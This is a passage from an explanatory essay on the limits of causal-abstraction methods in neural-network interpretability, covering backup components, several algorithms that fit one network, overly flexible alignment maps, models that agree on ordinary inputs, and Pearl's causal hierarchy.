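A researcher has to suspect that a backup exists before adding a variable for it. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, makes backups hard to find because it looks for directions within a hidden vector, usually in one layer at a time. A backup that responds to the primary's output has to be in a later layer of a transformer, so a search confined to the primary's layer can't align a variable with it.

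### A missing feature as the value "no"

Causal abstraction treats omissions the same way as other causes. If V stands for whether a model recognizes a name, then V is "no" for Michael Batkin and "yes" for Michael Jordan. We run the model on a question about Batkin (the base), replace V with its value from a question about Jordan (the source), and see whether the model stops declining to answer. If it does, declining depends on V being "no". Che and Li made such swaps in Gemma and found that changing a single recognition feature had little effect.

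Even a perfect score would not show whether the network represents the absence. We could replace V with $U = 1 - V$, which is "yes" when the model does *not* recognize the name. We can align any component with U as accurately as with V, because only the labels differ. We therefore have to look at the activations to find out whether an active feature marks unfamiliar names or a familiarity feature is merely inactive.

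A variable may also need more than two values to distinguish an absence from a negative value. Geiger and colleagues describe a model of how restaurant reviews affect a classifier's star rating, in which the quality of the food can be positive, negative or unknown. If the variable recorded only whether a review praises the food, a review that complains about the food would get the same value as one that never mentions it. With three values, we can take the activation from a review that doesn't mention food, insert it while the classifier processes a review that praises the food, and check whether the rating falls as far as it would with the activation from a review that complains about it.

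Geiger and colleagues model an ablation as a yes-or-no variable for whether the researcher has erased a concept. The variable is "no" in every ordinary run, even when the input lacks the concept. They note that this causal model has no variable for the concept itself, so an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

The researcher also decides which absences get a variable. Causal abstraction can check those variables once the researcher has chosen them, but it gives no reason to include the gardener's omission and leave out the Queen's. Because it tests for dependence, even a perfect score can't show whether an absence ever *produces* anything.

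### Several simple models can fit one network

If causal abstraction identified the algorithm that a network uses, at most one of several conflicting algorithms should pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms:

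$$(p \text{ or } q) \text{ and not } (p \text{ and } q), \qquad (p \text{ and not } q) \text{ or } (q \text{ and not } p).$$

Both fit perfectly, and the researchers found 159 alignments with 100% accuracy. They also searched for circuits without assuming an algorithm, and found 85 that computed the function without error.

The two algorithms imply different causes. Suppose $p$ is true and $q$ is false. In the left algorithm, the output depends on two intermediate results, "$p$ or $q$" and "not both $p$ and $q$". In the right one, it depends only on "$p$ and not $q$", while the other branch is inactive. So we could apply the same definition of an actual cause to the same run of the same network and get two different explanations.

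The 85 circuits are less troubling. We would expect more than one from redundancy alone, because either copy of a duplicated fact is sufficient on its own.

Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, so the different explanations cannot be reconciled by saying that they serve different purposes. They say researchers could either ask only that an explanation let us predict or control the network, in which case several can be equally good, or keep demanding a single explanation and adopt stricter criteria.

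Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do not require a single algorithm. They test whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying what it is. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the way it works unchanged. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's internal representations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

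However, redundancy is also a problem for their method. To make variants, they use causal interventions to identify which components don't matter. A search that misses a backup component would classify it as unimportant. Altering it would then produce a "variant" that behaves the same on ordinary inputs but no longer recovers when the primary component fails.

### Alignments that are too flexible

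A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the network's hidden states before dividing them into groups. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, a linear map. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to assume that every feature is linear, and they cite recurrent networks with features that no rotation can isolate. Their definition therefore allows any reversible map.

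Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty. With no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
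- The network has enough structure to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, a hidden state that preserves everything about the input also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A sufficiently complex map can extract those values. After the researcher swaps one, the map can choose a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to convert the chosen state into an output.

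Their experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not. They used Pythia language models on indirect object identification and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which represents whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

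This last result is a reason to prefer linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Another defense is to test the map on new inputs. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences didn't appear in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. A map that fails on new names has probably memorized the old ones, so this test is useful, and researchers can run it without settling how networks encode features.

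The theorem also limits what we can learn by adding a second variable. The duplicate model and the backup model give the same answer on every input, so with an unrestricted map, both would fit any network that meets the theorem's assumptions. We can distinguish overdetermination from preemption only if we fix in advance which part of the network each variable maps to, for example by assigning $V_1$ to one attention head and $V_2$ to another.

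### Agreement on ordinary inputs

The network with two active copies and the one with a backup also give the same answer on every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, September 2026) proves more generally that if two models differ only in situations that never arise in the data, collecting more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

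They demonstrated it with images of three handwritten digits in which ink color always went with the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of this kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between color and size. The networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes for 26% of the edits, about as often as labels based only on color did.

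As a remedy, they start with a set of candidate models, run an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, and discard those that were wrong. They repeat this until no intervention below a chosen limit separates the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model is guaranteed to predict the results of all interventions below that limit correctly, including the ones nobody ran. For the digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

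If the candidates are the duplicate and backup models, we can choose between them with one intervention, inserting B's activation from a "yes" run into a "no" run. But suppose the network has a third active copy that neither candidate includes. The answer changes to "yes", so the procedure keeps the duplicate model and stops. That model predicts that silencing both A and B on a "yes" input will change the answer to "no". The answer will stay "yes" because the third copy is still active, but the procedure never tests this prediction because both candidates make it.

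Khanzadeh and colleagues report this kind of failure in their experiments. Some of their networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so the guarantees for interventions on that unit could be false without any sign of it. Twenty random interventions per guarantee exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Random checks are therefore an easy but far from reliable way to detect a route that nobody thought to include.

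### Pearl's hierarchy

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy separates claims by the evidence they need, and Joshi and colleagues use it to sort interpretability claims in their 2026 position paper. Its three levels are association, which concerns what occurs together in ordinary runs; intervention, which concerns what changes on average when we alter something; and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level does not generally support a claim at the next. For the network with two active copies, questions about A have a different answer at each level.

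| Level | Question about A | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is A active when the answer is "yes"? | always |
| Intervention | How often does swapping A's value change the answer? | in one of the four combinations |
| Counterfactual | On this "yes" input, would the answer have been different with A silent? | no |

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching and interchange interventions on the middle level. They hold that high interchange accuracy shows a regularity across pairs of inputs, whereas a claim such as "the model would not have said this without the feature" is a counterfactual. The standard way to establish a counterfactual is to infer the unrecorded factors from the actual case, change the variable of interest, and predict the result with those factors held fixed.

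Inferring unrecorded factors is the hard part for a patient or an economy, but a deterministic network has none, so we can skip that step. But Joshi and colleagues also say that a counterfactual requires a model that specifies what stays fixed, and this still matters for networks. "If A had been silent" could mean that the backup is free to respond or that it is held at its actual value. The answer is "yes" on the first reading and "no" on the second.

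Joshi and colleagues estimate that about half of 186 published claims can be read as saying more than the evidence supports, but this estimate relies largely on the judgment of language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial classifications, and seven models then classified the same claims independently. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found nothing to correct in 84%, and most of the errors were about where in a paper a claim appeared. Joshi and colleagues describe agreement among the models as a check on consistency, not proof that the classifications are right.

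The hierarchy guards well against inferring from a correlation that a model uses a feature, but not against missing a redundant cause. Joshi and colleagues treat a component as necessary if the output on a given input would have been different without it, which is the dependence test applied to a single case. A researcher who ran that test on A would have the right kind of evidence and would correctly conclude that the answer did not depend on A, but could still overlook A's part in producing it.
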